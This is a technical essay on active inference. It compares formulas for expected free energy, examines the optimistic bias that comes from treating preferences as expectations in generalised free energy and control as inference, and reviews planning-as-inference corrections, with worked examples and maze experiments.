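In G_energy, the entropy term favours policies that could lead to many different states, which Champion and colleagues describe as keeping the agent's options open. Expected energy is the average log probability that the target assigns to what the agent forecasts.

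Recent papers use different formulas. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) uses information gain and a preference distribution over observations. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) uses ambiguity and risk over states, and subtracts a novelty term that rewards the agent for learning its model's parameters. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), modellers can define preferences over observations when the agent can't see the state directly, and over states when it can.

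### How the formulas are related

One can split the joint target by observation, as T(o, s) = C(o)T(s|o). The divergence of the whole forecast from the target then has two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o,s|\pi)\,\|\,T(o,s)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,T(s|o)\big)\Big]$$

Add ambiguity to both sides. On the right, risk over observations plus ambiguity is G_obs. On the left, ambiguity cancels the part of the divergence that contains P(o|s), and G_energy remains. Therefore

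$$G_{\text{energy}} = G_{\text{obs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o|\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,T(s|o)\big)\Big]}_{\text{posterior mismatch}}$$

Splitting the target by state, as T(o, s) = C(s)T(o|s), gives a similar equation:

$$G_{\text{energy}} = G_{\text{states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(o|s)\,\|\,T(o|s)\big)\Big]}_{\text{likelihood mismatch}}$$

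Neither mismatch can be negative, so G_energy is at least as large as each of the other three, whatever the joint target.

Champion and colleagues go further by assuming that the target shares the generative model's likelihood mapping, T(o|s) = P(o|s). They call this the likelihood constraint. It means that in any given state, the agent wants whatever observations that state naturally produces. The likelihood mismatch is then zero, and

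$$G_{\text{obs}} = G_{\text{info}} \;\leq\; G_{\text{states}} = G_{\text{energy}}$$

Only the inequality and the equality on the right need the constraint.

Take the two-signal world, where the sensor is right 60 per cent of the time, and let the agent's preferences over states be (0.8, 0.2). Under the likelihood constraint, its preferences over signals are (0.56, 0.44). The scores are:

| In nats | Stay | Move |
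|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | 0.007 + 0.673 = **0.680** | 0.001 + 0.673 = **0.674** |
| − information gain − pragmatic value | −0.020 + 0.700 = **0.680** | −0.007 + 0.681 = **0.674** |
| Risk over states + ambiguity | 0.223 + 0.673 = **0.896** | 0.037 + 0.673 = **0.710** |
| − entropy − expected energy | −0.693 + 1.589 = **0.896** | −0.325 + 1.035 = **0.710** |

All four formulas favour moving, the state-based pair by 0.186 nats and the observation-based pair by only 0.006. Because the sensor is poor, a strong preference about states becomes a weak one about signals. With a precision parameter of 1, the agent moves with probability 0.546 if it scores states and 0.502 if it scores signals.

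The inequality can fail if the modeller specifies the two sets of preferences separately. Suppose the agent wants signals in the proportions (0.8, 0.2) but doesn't care which state it is in. "Stay" then scores 0.896 by risk over observations and 0.673 by risk over states, so the second score is smaller than the first, even though it is supposed to be an upper bound on it.

### A preference of 2 and −1

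Under the likelihood constraint, preferences over states determine preferences over signals. Each preferred signal probability is an average of the sensor's probabilities, weighted by the preferred states:

$$C(o) = \sum_s P(o|s)\,C(s), \qquad\text{or in matrix form}\qquad C_o = A\,C_s$$

Champion and colleagues ask what preferences over states would produce the original preferences over signals, (0.8, 0.2). If *x* is the preferred probability of state 1, then

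$$0.6\,x + 0.4\,(1-x) = 0.8 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = 2$$

The preferred probability of state 2 is then −1, so (2, −1) is not a probability distribution, even though its entries sum to one. Rescaling cannot fix this, because the matrix is invertible and the equation therefore has only one solution.

For *x* to lie between 0 and 1, the preferred probability of signal 1 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Even an agent that is certain to be in state 1 receives signal 1 only 60 per cent of the time, so no mixture of states can produce that signal more often.

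Every distribution over two states is a point on a line segment, with state 1 certain at one end and state 2 certain at the other. Distributions over two signals form a second segment. The matrix A maps the first segment onto the part of the second between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which is only its middle fifth. The point (0.8, 0.2) lies outside that part, so inverting A sends it to (2, −1), past the end of the first segment. With three states and three signals, the segments become triangles, and a noisy sensor maps the first triangle onto a smaller one inside the second.

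In a lossless mapping, each state always produces its own distinct signal. The matrix is a permutation matrix, which only relabels the corners, so the image covers the whole segment or triangle and every preference over signals corresponds to one over states. The posterior mismatch is also zero, because the signal identifies the state with certainty under both the forecast and the target. All four formulas therefore agree. The low-noise systems in the physics argument have this kind of mapping.

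The restriction relaxes quickly as the sensor becomes more accurate. With a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time, signal 1 can have any preferred probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and a preference of (0.8, 0.2) over signals corresponds to (0.875, 0.125) over states. With a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time, the same preference corresponds to (1, 0) over states. That is a valid distribution, but it gives infinite risk over states to any policy that might end in state 2. If the agent then learns that its sensor is less than 80 per cent accurate, the preference over signals no longer corresponds to any valid distribution over states, even though the agent's wishes have not changed.

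Champion and colleagues say that preferences over observations can be arbitrary only when the mapping is a permutation matrix. This is true when there are as many states as signals, but with more states, each signal only needs at least one state that always produces it. The agent that could "look" through a perfect sensor has four states, one for each combination of two locations and two sensors. The preferences (0.8, 0.2) over signals are valid for this agent, but any preferences over states that produce them must give at least half their probability to states with the perfect sensor. A modeller who specified only a preference for signal 1 would therefore also give the agent a preference for good sensors.

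### When the goal becomes the forecast

Champion and colleagues leave open whether factorising the target differently would recover all four formulas without restricting preferences. For a single joint target, the two mismatch equations largely answer this question. All four scores are equal only if both mismatches are zero, so the target would need the same likelihood and posterior as the forecast.

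These are the two conditions that ruled out converting one biased model into the other. With a noisy sensor like the one in the two-signal world, both can hold only if the agent prefers exactly the states it expects.

For example, an agent that moves expects state 1 with odds of 9 to 1. Signal 1 is 1.5 times as probable in state 1 as in state 2, so it raises the odds to 13.5 to 1. With preferred states of (0.8, 0.2), the same signal raises the target's odds from 4 to 6. The target's posterior odds reach 13.5 only if the agent prefers state 1 with odds of 9 to 1, as it already expects. If the agent stays, it expects the two states equally, so it would have to prefer them equally. With these matched preferences, the risk is zero under either policy. Both policies score 0.673 nats, all of it ambiguity, and the agent has no reason to choose one over the other.

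Champion and colleagues trace this double assumption to Parr and Friston's 2019 derivation. In a 2024 preprint of their paper, they also argued that modellers usually hold preferences constant during a run, whereas the marginal likelihood of a future observation changes whenever the agent learns something. If preferences had to equal that marginal likelihood, the agent's goals would therefore change with every new observation. In the published version, they allow that the two might coincide for a system at its steady state, but point out that active inference systems are not always at steady state.

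The target can stay biased if it shares only its posterior with the forecast. For example, it can combine a preferred signal distribution of (0.8, 0.2) with the forecast's posterior, as in one of the two constructions of a biased model. The posterior mismatch is then zero, so three of the formulas agree and give "stay" a score of 0.896, while risk over states plus ambiguity gives 0.680. This target works with any preference over signals, but its preferred states change with the policy.

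### Which formula has a justification?

The case for treating one formula as the definition depends on how that formula is derived. Champion and colleagues closely examine a derivation from *Active Inference*, the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. It assumes that the agent reaches its preferences at some future time, so that its forecast over states equals its preferred distribution at that time, and it yields risk over states plus ambiguity. The assumption resembles the steady-state condition in the physics argument, so anyone who doubts that condition will probably doubt this assumption too. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) starts from assumptions about the physics of large organisms and also arrives at risk and ambiguity about the external states of the world.

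The textbook then relates this expression to observations. As Champion and colleagues reproduce the steps, Parr and colleagues combine risk over states with the shared likelihood to get the joint divergence, split off the posterior mismatch, and drop it. They label what remains G(π), the symbol for expected free energy, although the derivation justifies the larger expression that includes the mismatch. MIT Press' *Active Inference Book Post-Publication Corrections* changes one equation in the same appendix, for updating beliefs about states, but leaves these steps as printed.

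Champion and colleagues summarise the position for each possible definition:

| Definition of expected free energy | Formulas they count as recovered | Justification they find |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states + ambiguity | Risk over states + ambiguity; entropy and expected energy | Yes |
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | All four | None so far |

On this account, a modeller has to choose between a definition that has a derivation and one that covers every formula. But Champion and colleagues apply a different standard to each definition. When risk over states is the definition, they reject the observation-based formulas, which are lower bounds on it, because minimising a lower bound doesn't guarantee minimising the quantity it bounds. When risk over observations is the definition, they accept the state-based formulas, which are upper bounds on it, arguing that "minimising the upper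 bound will also minimise the EFE".

That step is not valid in general. It works in perception because the surprise of the observation is fixed, but in planning, changing the policy changes both the bound and the quantity it bounds.

Suppose an agent can choose between two bowls. Each may contain fruit, wax fruit that looks exactly like fruit to the agent, or nothing. The agent's preferences over these states are 0.78 for fruit, 0.02 for wax fruit and 0.20 for an empty bowl. Applying the shared likelihood gives preferences over observations of 0.8 for "looks like fruit" and 0.2 for "looks empty". The agent knows that the left bowl always holds wax fruit, and that the right bowl holds real fruit 40 per cent of the time and is otherwise empty. Each state has only one possible appearance, so ambiguity is zero.

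| In nats | Left bowl (wax) | Right bowl (fruit or empty) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | 0.223 | 0.382 | Left |
| Risk over states + ambiguity | 3.912 | 0.392 | Right |

Every condition for the inequality holds, and each number in the lower row is larger than the one above it. But minimising the upper bound selects the right bowl, while minimising risk over observations plus ambiguity selects the left. The posterior mismatch that the derivation drops is 3.689 nats for the left bowl, and it accounts for all of the agent's aversion to wax. With a precision parameter of 1, the agent chooses wax 3 per cent of the time if it scores states and 54 per cent of the time if it scores observations.

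The upper bound still provides a guarantee, but a weaker one. An agent that picks the right bowl knows that its risk over observations there is at most 0.392, but not whether another bowl has a lower risk.

If recovering a formula means selecting the same policies as that formula, then each definition recovers only two, itself and the formula equal to it. Risk over observations then loses the advantage in coverage that Champion and colleagues give it, and risk over states keeps its justification. Champion and colleagues also ask, as an open empirical question, whether agents would behave differently under the two definitions. The bowl example shows, without an experiment, that they can.

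### Why working agents are unaffected

Champion and colleagues say that coherent implementations of active inference "clearly do" exist. A program can store preferences over observations or over states, use the matching formula, and plan sensibly. But it can't, in general, take a preference written for one formula and use it in another. In their preprint, they stated that agents in the observation-based setting cannot have arbitrary preferences over observations. In the published version, they limit this claim to cases that require preferences over both observations and states.

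*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* uses a version of the T-maze, a standard test. An agent starts at the centre of a maze with a reward in one of two arms, and a cue at a fourth location reveals which arm has the reward. Once the agent enters an arm, it cannot leave. The paper gives observations with a reward a weight of 3, those with neither reward nor loss a weight of 2, and those with a loss a weight of 1, regardless of location or cue.

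In the agent's model, the arms always produce a reward or a loss, and the other two locations never do. Half of the total weight therefore falls on combinations that the model rules out, such as a reward at the centre. No distribution over hidden states could produce these preferences, so they violate the likelihood constraint.

The agent still plans well. For the first move alone, the information-gain formula gives 2.485 nats for going to the cue, 2.727 for entering an arm and 3.178 for staying at the centre, so the agent favours the cue, which has the lowest score. Deleting the impossible combinations and rescaling the rest repairs the preferences, so that they correspond to a distribution over states. This lowers every score by the same 0.693 nats and leaves the choice unchanged. The two-signal agent's preferences can't be repaired this way, because both of its signals are possible and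 the sensor is too noisy.

When a model needs preferences over both states and observations, Champion and colleagues consider it safer to specify the preferences over states and calculate the preferences over observations from them. They acknowledge that this is often impractical. In agents built from neural networks, the hidden states are whatever representation the network has learned, and a modeller may not be able to tell which of them the agent should prefer. Even in simpler agents, the modeller needs a complete generative model before specifying preferences over its states, whereas the observations are available from the start.

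Some current models use both kinds of preference anyway. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) uses preference priors over desired states and desired observations, and interprets them as exponentiated rewards. Two sets of rewards don't have to satisfy C_o = A C_s, since an agent can be rewarded separately for a state and for an observation. If they don't, they are not the two marginals of one shared-likelihood target, and the inequality between the formulas no longer applies to them.

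## Does treating preferred outcomes as expected outcomes distort prediction?

A preference that multiplies the generative model can change what the agent predicts as well as what it chooses. Parr and Friston built this effect into a version of active inference in 2019, and they acknowledge that it produces an "optimistic distortion of beliefs" about the agent's future. They reply that the agent's score includes a penalty for the distortion. In a simple gamble, however, that penalty is too small to prevent a bad choice.

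### Future observations as hidden states

In the version with expected free energy, the preference distribution C is outside the generative model and acts only through the prior over policies. Parr and Friston's alternative, generalised free energy, includes future observations in the model from the start. It treats them as hidden states, unknown quantities about which the agent has beliefs until they arrive. The preference becomes a factor of the model, next to the likelihood mapping:

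$$\frac{1}{Z}\,P(o|s)\,C(o)$$

Z rescales the product so that it sums to one. For observations that have already arrived, the preference factor is flat, and generalised free energy reduces to variational free energy. The agent can therefore use one quantity for both perception and planning, as the proposal intended.

For one step into the future, the score of a policy is

$$\mathcal{G}(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s|\pi)\,\|\,P(s|\pi)\big)}_{\text{complexity}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \text{ambiguity}$$

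Here P(s|π) is the prediction from the transition probabilities, and Q(s|π) is the agent's belief about what will happen. With expected free energy, the belief equals the prediction, so the complexity is zero. With generalised free energy, the agent adjusts its belief to minimise the whole sum, accepting some complexity if risk falls by more.

Suppose the agent in the two-signal world stays where it is and prefers signal 1, with C = (0.8, 0.2). Its transition probabilities give state 1 a probability of 0.5. Raising its belief in state 1 to 0.566 minimizes the sum of complexity and risk, adding 0.009 nats of complexity but lowering the risk from 0.223 to 0.205. The agent is now slightly optimistic about a state that it can't influence. The complexity term keeps the belief well short of full agreement with the preference. Full agreement would leave the agent with no reason to choose one policy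 over another.

The formula for the score omits Z as if it were constant, but Parr and Friston define Z as a sum over observations only, so it depends on the hidden state. In the two-signal world, Z is 0.56 in state 1 and 0.44 in state 2. With a perfect sensor, Z equals the preference for the one observation that the state can produce. Keeping Z in the score would then cancel the preference and leave the agent with no goal. The scheme therefore works only if C is an unnormalised weight on the model, not part of a proper conditional probability.

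### What the simulations compared

Parr and Friston ran an agent of each kind through a version of the T-maze in which the correct arm produced the reward 90 per cent of the time. Each agent planned four steps ahead and chose among ten policies. Both agents went to the cue first and then to the arm it indicated.

Both schemes use the same formula for the policy probabilities, but the agents put different beliefs into it. At the start, both agents expected to visit the cue next. The agent using expected free energy expected to stay there, whereas the agent using generalised free energy expected to end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward. This expectation also affected its beliefs about earlier steps. Since an agent can't leave a reward arm, one that expects to finish there has some reason to think it will arrive early.

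In this maze, the optimistic agent made the better prediction, since both agents went on to a reward arm. The other agent probably mispredicted its own behavior because its policies were fixed sequences of actions. Before seeing the cue, it could not represent a plan to go wherever the cue pointed.

The comparison of beliefs over time covers only the agent's location, which the agent largely controls. Optimism about location is partly a forecast of the agent's own choices, which it can make come true, but it can't choose which arm holds the reward. By the same equations, an agent considering going straight to the left arm should become more confident that the reward is on the left. The simulations don't show whether this ever leads to a worse choice.

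### Conditioning on success

Machine-learning researchers had met a similar problem in control as inference, where the agent infers its actions on the assumption that it succeeded. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard construction. His version of the success variable, called an optimality variable, appears at every time step and depends on the reward *r*:

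$$P(\text{success}\,|\,s,a) = e^{\,r(s,a)}$$

This is a valid probability only if no reward is above zero. A modeller can ensure that by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward. The agent then assumes it succeeded at every step and applies Bayes' rule, which makes the posterior probability of a course of events proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward.

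Levine admits that this definition of success may seem "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, but argues that it leads to a natural posterior over actions. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) repeats the phrase as a criticism and attributes the definition's popularity to mathematical convenience. It instead proposes inferring the probability that the optimal policy would visit each state and take each action there.

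When each action has only one possible result, conditioning on success changes only the agent's beliefs about its actions. When chance is involved, Bayes' rule also changes its beliefs about chance events, because success may be due to good luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the same problem as Levine: the inferred transitions are biased towards favourable outcomes, and the resulting policies are risk-seeking.

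### A gamble

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A leads to a good or a terrible outcome with equal probability, and action B always leads to a medium outcome. The last column of the table shows the preference distribution, which is obtained by rescaling the exponentiated rewards.

| Outcome | Reward | Exponential of reward | Preference, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 1 | 0.731 |
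| Medium | −1 | 0.368 | 0.269 |
| Terrible | −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000033 |

If the agent takes A, its probability of "success" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.000045, or almost exactly 0.5. If it takes B, the probability is 0.368. An agent that conditions on success, and has no initial bias towards either action, chooses A with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.368), or about 0.58, and B with probability 0.42. It also becomes 99.995 per cent certain that A will turn out well, although A depends on the toss of a fair coin.

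Expected reward gives the opposite ranking. It is −5 for A and −1 for B. So does risk under the unbiased forecast:

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.731} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.000033} \approx 4.62 \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad \ln\frac{1}{0.269} \approx 1.31$$

The agent sees the outcome exactly, so ambiguity is zero and these figures are also the expected free energies. With a precision parameter of 1, the agent chooses B with probability 0.965.

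A is the right choice if the agent cares only about a prize that it is sure to win after a good outcome and has a 37 per cent chance of winning after a medium one, because A then offers the better chance of winning. But for such an agent, a terrible outcome is hardly worse than a moderately bad one, since both mean almost certainly missing the prize. And even with good reason to choose A, the agent would still be wrong to believe that the coin is nearly certain to land in its favour.

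### Is the penalty for optimism large enough?

Parr and Friston's reply is that the complexity term charges for the distortion, and so favours policies that lead to preferred outcomes without contradicting the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The gamble gives us a way to test this. For A, the generalised score is lowest when the agent believes in the good outcome with probability 0.993:

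| In nats | Complexity | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, believing the coin is fair | 0 | 4.620 | 4.620 |
| A, with the optimistic belief | 0.653 | 0.340 | 0.993 |
| B | 0 | 1.313 | 1.313 |

So the agent incurs a penalty of 0.653 nats for its optimism but avoids 4.280 nats of risk. With both amounts counted, A scores better than B, and the agent chooses A with probability 0.579.

The penalty for being certain of an outcome with probability *p* is at most −ln *p*. This is 0.693 nats for a fair coin toss and 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand windfall, so the penalty does discourage an agent from counting on a lottery win. It is much weaker when the agent is ignoring a danger. The penalty for ruling out a disaster that has a one-in-ten chance of happening is only 0.105 nats, however bad the disaster would be.

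Levine describes the same arrangement in control as inference. The agent reasons as though it could influence chance events, and it incurs a penalty that depends on how far its assumed dynamics depart from the true ones. In the gamble, the penalty for assuming that the coin always lands in its favor is 0.693 nats, which is still less than the 1 nat penalty for the medium outcome.

The distortion also affects how well each agent predicts its own future:

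| Method | Chance of choosing A | Belief that A would go well | Predicted chance of a terrible outcome | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | 0.576 | 0.99995 | 0.003% | 28.8% |
| Generalised free energy | 0.579 | 0.993 | 0.4% | 29.0% |
| Expected free energy | 0.035 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The optimistic agents correct their beliefs once they see the outcome, but by then they have already taken the gamble. The optimistic agent in the T-maze could act to make its prediction come true, but no action in this example can change how the coin lands.

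### Why the average has to come from the forecast

Risk weights each outcome by its forecast probability, so the terrible outcome gets half the weight in A's score, whatever the agent wants. If that outcome's reward were −1,000 instead of −10, A's expected reward would fall to about −500 and its risk would rise to about 500 nats.

Conditioning on success exponentiates the rewards before averaging them, so the terrible outcome adds almost nothing to the average, and making it worse can remove only that small amount. If its reward were −1,000 instead of −10, the agent would still choose A with probability 0.576.

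Even when an agent uses an unbiased forecast, its preferences affect its predictions by changing what it will do. The agent expects to choose B because it dislikes the terrible outcome, so it accurately predicts only a 1.8 per cent overall chance of that outcome. Its prediction of what would happen if it took A remains fifty-fifty.

Even when an agent predicts accurately, minimising risk can lead to a different choice from maximising expected reward. If the terrible outcome had a reward of −3, B would still have the higher expected reward, at −1 against −1.5. But the gamble, A, would have the lower risk, at 1.16 nats against 1.35, because a wider spread of outcomes lowers risk for a given expected reward.

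Levine solves this by fixing the transition probabilities at their true values and letting inference change only the policy, which in his work is a rule that picks an action for each state. The agent then maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its choice of actions. In the gamble it chooses B with probability 0.982. Levine finds this "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from ordinary inference in a probabilistic model, but he shows that it is still variational inference if the agent may consider only distributions that contain the true dynamics. Like the unbiased forecast, this restriction prevents the agent's preferences from distorting its predictions of what each action will lead to.

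### The 2024 correction

The entropy of the agent's actions causes a separate problem. Suppose an agent first chooses between two rooms and then presses one of ten buttons. In the first room, one button gives a reward of 0 and the other nine give −10. In the second room, every button gives −1. The outcomes are deterministic, so the agent should enter the first room and press the button that gives 0. But an agent that conditions on success adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the buttons in each room, getting about 1 for the first room and 3.68 for the second. It enters the second room with probability 0.79 because that room offers ten acceptable ways to finish.

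Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, trace this kind of error to one term. They write each type of inference as the maximisation of an average log probability plus an entropy, and show that the types differ only in the entropy. Marginal inference, the ordinary kind, counts uncertainty about both the next state and the action:

$$\text{marginal:}\;\; H(s_{t+1}, a_t\,|\,s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{planning:}\;\; H(s_{t+1}\,|\,s_t, a_t)$$

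The difference between the two is H(a_t|s_t), the agent's uncertainty about its own action. The correction removes the credit for that uncertainty. In the example, the second room loses its bonus of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, for having ten equally good buttons. The rooms are then worth 0 and −1, so the agent enters the first room.

The correction doesn't remove the credit for good luck. The quantity that it makes the agent maximise is

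$$F_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\pi}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]$$

where R is the total reward, π is a state-dependent policy, and λ controls the agent's attitude to risk. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues state plainly that an agent with λ above zero seeks risk, and that it maximises expected reward only in the limit as λ approaches zero. The gamble shows how much this matters:

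| λ | Value of A | Value of B | Belief that A would go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −1 | 0.99995 |
| 0.5 | −1.37 | −1 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | −3.80 | −1 | 0.731 |
| 0.01 | −4.88 | −1 | 0.525 |
| Limit at 0 | −5 | −1 | 0.5 |

At λ = 1 the corrected agent still prefers A. Its choice is worse than before, since it now takes A every time instead of 58 per cent of the time. It switches to B when λ falls below about 0.69, but its belief about the coin remains badly distorted until λ is much smaller.

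Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested an approximate version of their method on 5,000 small random decision problems. When the results of actions were highly random, it beat the other types of inference, even when those were computed exactly. When the results were nearly certain, exact methods that search for the single best course of events did better. Rewards in these problems were all-or-nothing, so the most rewarding policy was also the one most likely to succeed, and a risk-seeking agent would have made the same choices. On tasks from a 2011 planning competition, they set λ close to zero, and the method clearly outperformed its strongest rival in the two domains with the most randomness.

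Researchers have since brought the correction into active inference. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) and *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* both write it as a penalty on action uncertainty, added to variational free energy. In the second paper's experiments, the penalty alone helped only a little. Over 1,000 episodes of Frozen Lake, a grid with hidden holes, the success rate rose from 51.9 to 54.5 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. In Wumpus World, where the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, it rose from 1.2 to 5.5 per cent.

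That paper also says that the penalty stops an agent from relying on lucky outcomes that its policy can't bring about, and that the result is equivalent to maximising expected reward. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026), which uses epistemic priors to make planning seek information, describes the correction similarly. The gamble is a counterexample at λ = 1. Even with the penalty, the agent chooses A, because the lowest free energy is 0.693 nats for A, from assuming that the coin lands well, and 1 nat for B. An appendix to *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* acknowledges that terms for the dynamics and entropy remain in the objective. Through those terms, the agent can still assume good luck in exchange for added free energy. To get B, the modeller must also hold the transition probabilities at their true values,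 as Levine does, or make λ small.

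## Can planning be one inference while preferences stay a separate factor?

Nuijten and colleagues want an agent to plan in the same way as it perceives, by minimising variational free energy, with no separate procedure for scoring policies. Their model keeps preferences in a separate factor alongside an unbiased predictive model, and adds three more factors that make the agent seek information. A preprint by de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues appeared in April 2025 and the peer-reviewed version in June 2026. The mathematics does turn planning into a single minimisation, but the resulting posterior combines all the factors, so a preference that is separate in the model can still affect the predictions.

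### The model and its three epistemic priors

Let *s* and *o* now stand for whole sequences of future states and observations, and θ for unknown parameters, such as which arm of a maze holds the reward. The model is a product:

$$\underbrace{P(o,s,\theta,\pi)}_{\text{predictive model}}\;\;\underbrace{C(s)}_{\text{preference}}\;\;\underbrace{\varepsilon(\pi)\,\varepsilon(s)\,\varepsilon(o,s)}_{\text{epistemic priors}}$$

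The epistemic priors are

$$\varepsilon(\pi) \propto \exp\big(H(Q(s|\pi))\big)$$

$$\varepsilon(s) \propto \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{Q(\theta|s)}\big[H(Q(o|s,\theta))\big]\big)$$

$$\varepsilon(o,s) \propto \exp\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\theta|o,s)\,\|\,Q(\theta|s)\big)\big)$$

Here Q is the posterior, the agent's beliefs about the future once inference has finished. Each prior multiplies the probability of whatever it favours:

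| Prior | What it rewards | Example weights |
|---|---|---|
| ε(π) | Policies that leave many future states open | 2 for two equally likely states, 1 for a single certain state |
| ε(s) | States with predictable observations | 1 for a perfect sensor, 0.51 for one that is right 60 per cent of the time |
| ε(o, s) | Observations that change beliefs about parameters | 2 for a cue that settles which of two equally likely arms holds the reward, 1 for an uninformative signal |

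The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each factor adds its own term to the free energy:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln\frac{Q(o,s,\theta,\pi)}{P(o,s,\theta,\pi)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln C(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ln\varepsilon(\pi) + \ln\varepsilon(s) + \ln\varepsilon(o,s)\big]$$

The prior over policies contributes minus the entropy of the predicted states. Together with the preference term, this makes the risk over states:

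$$-\mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[\ln C(s)\big] - H\big(Q(s|\pi)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s|\pi)\,\|\,C(s)\big)$$

The prior over states contributes the ambiguity. The prior over observations and states contributes minus the novelty, which is the expected information gain about the parameters. Adding everything up gives

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big] + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o,s,\theta,\pi)\,\|\,P(o,s,\theta,\pi)\big)}_{\text{complexity}}$$

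where G is risk over states plus ambiguity minus novelty. The proof assumes that, in the posterior, a policy affects observations and parameters only through the states.

Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce this result. The theorem shows that a variational problem exists whose objective contains expected free energy, but not that an agent must have these priors. A modeller could replace expected free energy with another score, as with the prior over policies in the standard scheme.

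### What the complexity term does to the choice of policy

Minimising F over policies gives

$$Q(\pi) = \sigma\big(\ln P(\pi) - G(\pi) - B(\pi)\big), \qquad B(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o,s,\theta|\pi)\,\|\,P(o,s,\theta|\pi)\big)$$

The usual softmax doesn't contain B. If the agent's beliefs about each policy match its predictive model exactly, B is zero and the formula reduces to the usual softmax. But the agent will choose other beliefs whenever that reduces G by more than it increases B.

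In the two-signal world, suppose the agent's preferences over states are (0.8, 0.2), and hold the sensor's probabilities fixed. The usual scheme predicts state 1 with probability 0.5 for "stay" and 0.9 for "move". The single minimisation changes both predictions:

| In nats, except the first row | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in state 1 | 0.667 | 0.857 |
| Risk over states | 0.049 | 0.011 |
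| Ambiguity | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Complexity | 0.057 | 0.009 |
| **Total** | **0.778** | **0.693** |
| Usual expected free energy | 0.896 | 0.710 |

The agent now moves with probability 0.521 instead of 0.546. It has partly closed the gap between its predictions and its preferences by changing the predictions, so it has less reason to move.

In the April 2025 preprint, de Vries and colleagues interpret the complexity term as a drive to limit the damage from bounded computing resources, such as a deadline of a few milliseconds. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent in the table calculates everything exactly and still has positive complexity. Its complexity is positive because it trades accuracy against preference.

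### Three mazes

Nuijten and colleagues compared three objectives to find out what the epistemic priors add. The first had only the predictive model and the preference. The second added the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which removes the credit for uncertain actions. The third had the epistemic priors but no planning correction.

The T-maze had five locations: a start, a junction, two arms and a cue that showed which arm held the reward. The agent could move only between neighbouring locations and planned four steps ahead. In all 200 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward. The other two agents never visited the cue and succeeded in 48 and 52 per cent of episodes, about as often as they would have by guessing.

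The incentive to head for the cue was a small part of the objective. The free energy had almost stopped falling after about 500 optimisation steps, but the agent needed about 1,500 steps to reach full success. Over that period, the probability of heading for the cue rose from about 0.05 to 0.41.

The Reactivity Maze tested whether an agent could plan to react to random outcomes. It had five ordinary locations, a safe location that the agent could never leave, and a cue. A knob with settings from 0 to 4 controlled how reliably the agent's movements worked. At the lowest setting, any attempt to move sent the agent to the safe location, and at the highest, every movement succeeded. With the knob at its maximum, the reward was 1 for finishing at the correct goal and −1 for finishing at a wrong one. Finishing in the safe location gave a reward of 0.33. The cue revealed the correct goal, but leaving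 the cue put the agent in a random ordinary location, so the right next move depended on where it landed.

| Method, 200 episodes | Visited the cue | Reached the goal | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0% | 0% | 0.33 |
| Preference and planning correction | 0% | 17% | 0.18 |
| Preference and epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Standard expected free energy, fixed sequences | 66% | 61% | 0.56 |
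| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 94% | 0.96 |

The standard method scores fixed sequences of actions, so it undervalues a cue that is useful only if the agent can respond to it. Sophisticated Inference, an existing method, searches a tree of possible futures and works out what the agent would believe in each. The new method represents a response to each state because its posterior covers states and actions jointly, so the agent can read off the probability of each action in each state. This seems the strongest practical argument for treating planning as one inference.

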